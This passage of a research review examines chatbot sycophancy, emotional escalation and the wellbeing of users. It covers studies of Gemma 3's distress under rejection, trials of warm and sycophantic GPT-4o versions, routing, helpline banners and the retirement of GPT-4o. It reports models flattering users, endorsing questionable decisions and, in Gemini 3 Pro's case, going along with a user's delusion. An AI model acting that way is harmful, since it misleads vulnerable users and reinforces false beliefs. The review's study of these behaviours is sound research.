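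Anthropic invented relationship problems in which users criticise Claude's first assessment or give a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since much else changed between the two models.

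### Gemma's response to repeated rejection

A chatbot's language can become more emotional over a conversation even when the user stays calm. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. The tasks included number puzzles with no solution and ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress), and a second model gave similar ratings. These ratings measure the models' emotional language. They don't measure users' feelings or show whether the models feel anything.

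The wording of Google's Gemma 3 27B became much more distressed over eight turns. The model apologised, insulted itself and sometimes lapsed into capital letters and crying emojis. Google's Gemini models also became self-critical but stayed coherent. Fewer than 1 per cent of conversations with the other companies' models reached a score of 5 in the eight-turn test.

The researchers then changed what Gemma could see. The table gives the results for the impossible puzzles.

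| What Gemma saw | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | 1.5 | 5.5 | About 80% by turn 5 |
| Rejections, with its earlier replies hidden | 1.7 | 3.4 | About 14% by turn 5 |
| Neutral messages such as "Continue" | 1.7 | 1.7 | Almost none |

Rejection was therefore necessary for the rise, and hiding Gemma's earlier replies removed a little over half of it. This fits Mehta and colleagues' estimate that a chatbot's own past messages strongly influence its next one, and it is better causal evidence because the researchers changed the history themselves. But the hidden replies contained failed attempts at the puzzle as well as emotional language. The researchers could have separated the two by removing only the distress and leaving the attempts in place.

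Gemma's frustration seems to come from the later stages of its training. Before those stages, Gemma and two comparable models, Qwen and OLMo, expressed similar amounts of frustration when continuing a half-finished reply. Later training increased the frustration in Gemma's continuations and reduced it in the other two models'. Soligo and colleagues couldn't determine which part of the later training was responsible because they had no access to Google's training data.

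The researchers first told Gemma in its prompts that it was naturally calm and that not solving a puzzle was fine. This cut its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies still scored 5 or more. They kept the calmest replies, removed the reassuring words from the prompts, and paired 280 of these replies with frustrated ones to the same questions. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to make the calm reply in each pair more likely and the frustrated one less likely.

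After one pass through the pairs of calm and frustrated replies, the share of Gemma's replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent across all the tests. The improvement carried over to ordinary questions, although the pairs contained only puzzles, and scores for mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall. Training Gemma to imitate calm replies, without frustrated ones for comparison, didn't work. Training on the pairs changes the model itself, whereas the limits on activations that Lu and colleagues tested act during each reply.

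The retrained model was much better at avoiding distress than at recovering from it. When the researchers gave it the beginning of a severely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more. No other model recovered consistently either. A similar method might teach a chatbot to stay calm with a furious user, but the researchers didn't test that. A model that stays calm when a user rejects its answers could still join in a user's anger at Dana.

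### Trials of friendlier chatbots

Randomised trials are the best way to learn how a design affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), an early four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They used text or one of two voices, and discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. The trial didn't vary whether the chatbot agreed with people.

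*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial with the same kind of 28-day design. When the researchers told people to discuss personal matters, 43.1 per cent of conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 9.6 per cent when people chose their own subjects. The paper concludes that such support is better only when people choose it, but that it changes their preferences even when they don't choose it. If so, a chatbot shouldn't steer people into emotional conversations they didn't ask for.

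In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and claimed to have had experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal problems or politics.

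People initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Even so, users of these versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and the most extreme one put people off. A company that tests a new personality for only a few days will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy it later.

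Using a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot for four weeks had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss personal problems had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People felt a little more positive after talking to the warmer versions, but this benefit shrank.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependence, based on wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That figure shouldn't be taken as a rate of addiction, because small random changes in someone's ratings could put them in this group. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version rather than a distant one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When relationship-seeking versions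 were combined with personal conversations, there was one extra person for every 11.

### A trial of more agreeable chatbots

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement from tone. The team, which included all three researchers behind the study of warm models, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. Many suggested topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

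The sycophantic version made people feel better and more understood after each conversation than the neutral version did. It also left them slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. Emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the three versions. People who used the sycophantic version were more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than people who used the neutral version. This resembles Batista and Griffiths' finding that agreement mostly keeps people from losing confidence.

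In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to protect them from flattery.

Chatbots designed for a specific purpose may do more good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app with students at several institutions. By the sixth week, the app group reported more positive emotion than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. This suggests that regular conversations with an AI can improve people's mood, though the comparison doesn't show which features helped.

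None of these trials tracked anger, fear, grandiosity or despair from message to message. They also mostly studied ordinary users in short daily conversations, so they can't show whether a neutral chatbot would prevent a delusional spiral in someone who hasn't slept for two days.

### Sending a conversation to another model or a person

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company was testing this by the end of the month. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switches models temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

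OpenAI hasn't reported how routing affects users. Routing will probably help only if the new model treats the earlier conversation as a warning. GPT-5.2 Instant did this when it received Lee's history, but Gemini 3 Pro went along with the delusion. Another weakness is that, after a temporary switch, the original model may continue a long conversation that contains only one careful reply. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a single bad reply in their simulations, later replies improved only modestly.

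Companies also direct users to other people. On Anthropic's website, a small model checks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines for the user's country. Common Sense Media (2026), an outside organisation, tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers. It found that Claude offered crisis resources and maintained its response when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. The tests do not show whether users call the helplines.

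The banner also appears only if the user says something alarming. Anthropic has a separate procedure for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from another person, and uses it to assess how specific and immediate any suicide risk is. OpenAI received this kind of report from the woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. Anthropic gives no figures on how often its procedure leads to action or what happens to the people concerned.

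### Breaks, resets and closed conversations

OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but it hasn't reported whether people stop. A reminder is easy to dismiss, especially for someone who is elated and thinks they are close to a great discovery. It could still help a tired person who has lost track of time, and Ms. A had lost sleep before both of her psychotic episodes. OpenAI could test this by showing reminders to a random half of users and comparing how long each group keeps chatting, particularly at night.

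A firm limit on session length would be harder to ignore. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI went further and announced that it would end open-ended role-play for under-18s. There seem to be no published results on whether this made teenagers safer or just sent them to other chatbots.

Starting a new conversation clears the model's context, which should help if its own earlier replies are driving the escalation. The experiment in which Soligo and colleagues hid Gemma's replies supports this, but only for the model's language. The user still remembers the earlier conversation. In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chatbot's history after every conversation, yet people felt increasingly understood by it. Users can also paste the old material into the new conversation, as one person in Moore and colleagues' logs did.

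Kirk and colleagues' trial tested the effect of memory on users more directly, by giving a random half of the chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, but memory had no detectable effect on their mental health or how engaging they found the chatbot. It did make them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and AI as more conscious. Switching memory off would therefore probably change little for most people. It may matter much more for someone like John Jacquez, who already had delusions when ChatGPT gained access to all his past conversations.

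The most abrupt measure is to let the chatbot end a conversation. Parisi (2025), in *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gained this ability for rare cases of abuse. Anthropic introduced it mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare, and there is no published evidence of its effect on users. Ending the conversation would be a poor default when a user is in despair or paranoid, since a frightened person might take it as proof that even the chatbot had turned against them.

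### False alarms and privacy

Any system that looks for rare danger will raise many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

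The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. An unnecessary helpline banner is a small annoyance, and switching to a more careful model isn't much worse. Closing an account or contacting someone's family by mistake could do real harm, so these steps need much stronger evidence and human review. Human review can fail too, as when a reviewer at OpenAI restored the stalker's account.

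Monitoring a whole conversation, or several, should reduce false alarms because a company can infer very little from a single ambiguous message. But this monitoring also requires the company to keep and analyse some of the most private things people write. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and doesn't use them for general personalisation. In its tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. If a summary wrongly records that someone has threatened a relative, it could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later conversations.

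Users who know that the system monitors their conversations may also say less. Someone with suicidal thoughts might avoid mentioning them in case the company acts on the disclosure, and would then not be referred to a helpline. The companies don't report in their posts whether this happens.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Replacing a model that endorses delusions may protect some users, but it can distress others. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, then temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after an outcry. One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) after the switch, described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and wrote, "I cried all morning." In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o the following month, and thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o.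 *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that many Replika users were similarly distraught when that company scaled back its chatbot's romantic features.

Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman dispute this because the three models they tested had almost identical empathy scores, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. Their evidence isn't convincing, because they instructed all three models to be warm, which could hide differences in the models' default warmth. The scores were also close to the maximum, and a rubric for clinical empathy may not measure what people miss about a familiar companion.

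Part of the distress came from how OpenAI managed the replacement of GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by subject. About 30 per cent dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. Users also discussed how much notice they got, how quickly the company retired the model, and whether the replacement was ready. Longer notice and a period with both models available might make the loss easier, but they would also give people who are becoming delusional more time with the old model.

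Attachment can form quickly even in ordinary users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, and 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. This distress is a harm, but it doesn't show that keeping GPT-4o would have been better for its users. Jacquez began to doubt his delusions during the brief period in August 2025 when he couldn't use it.
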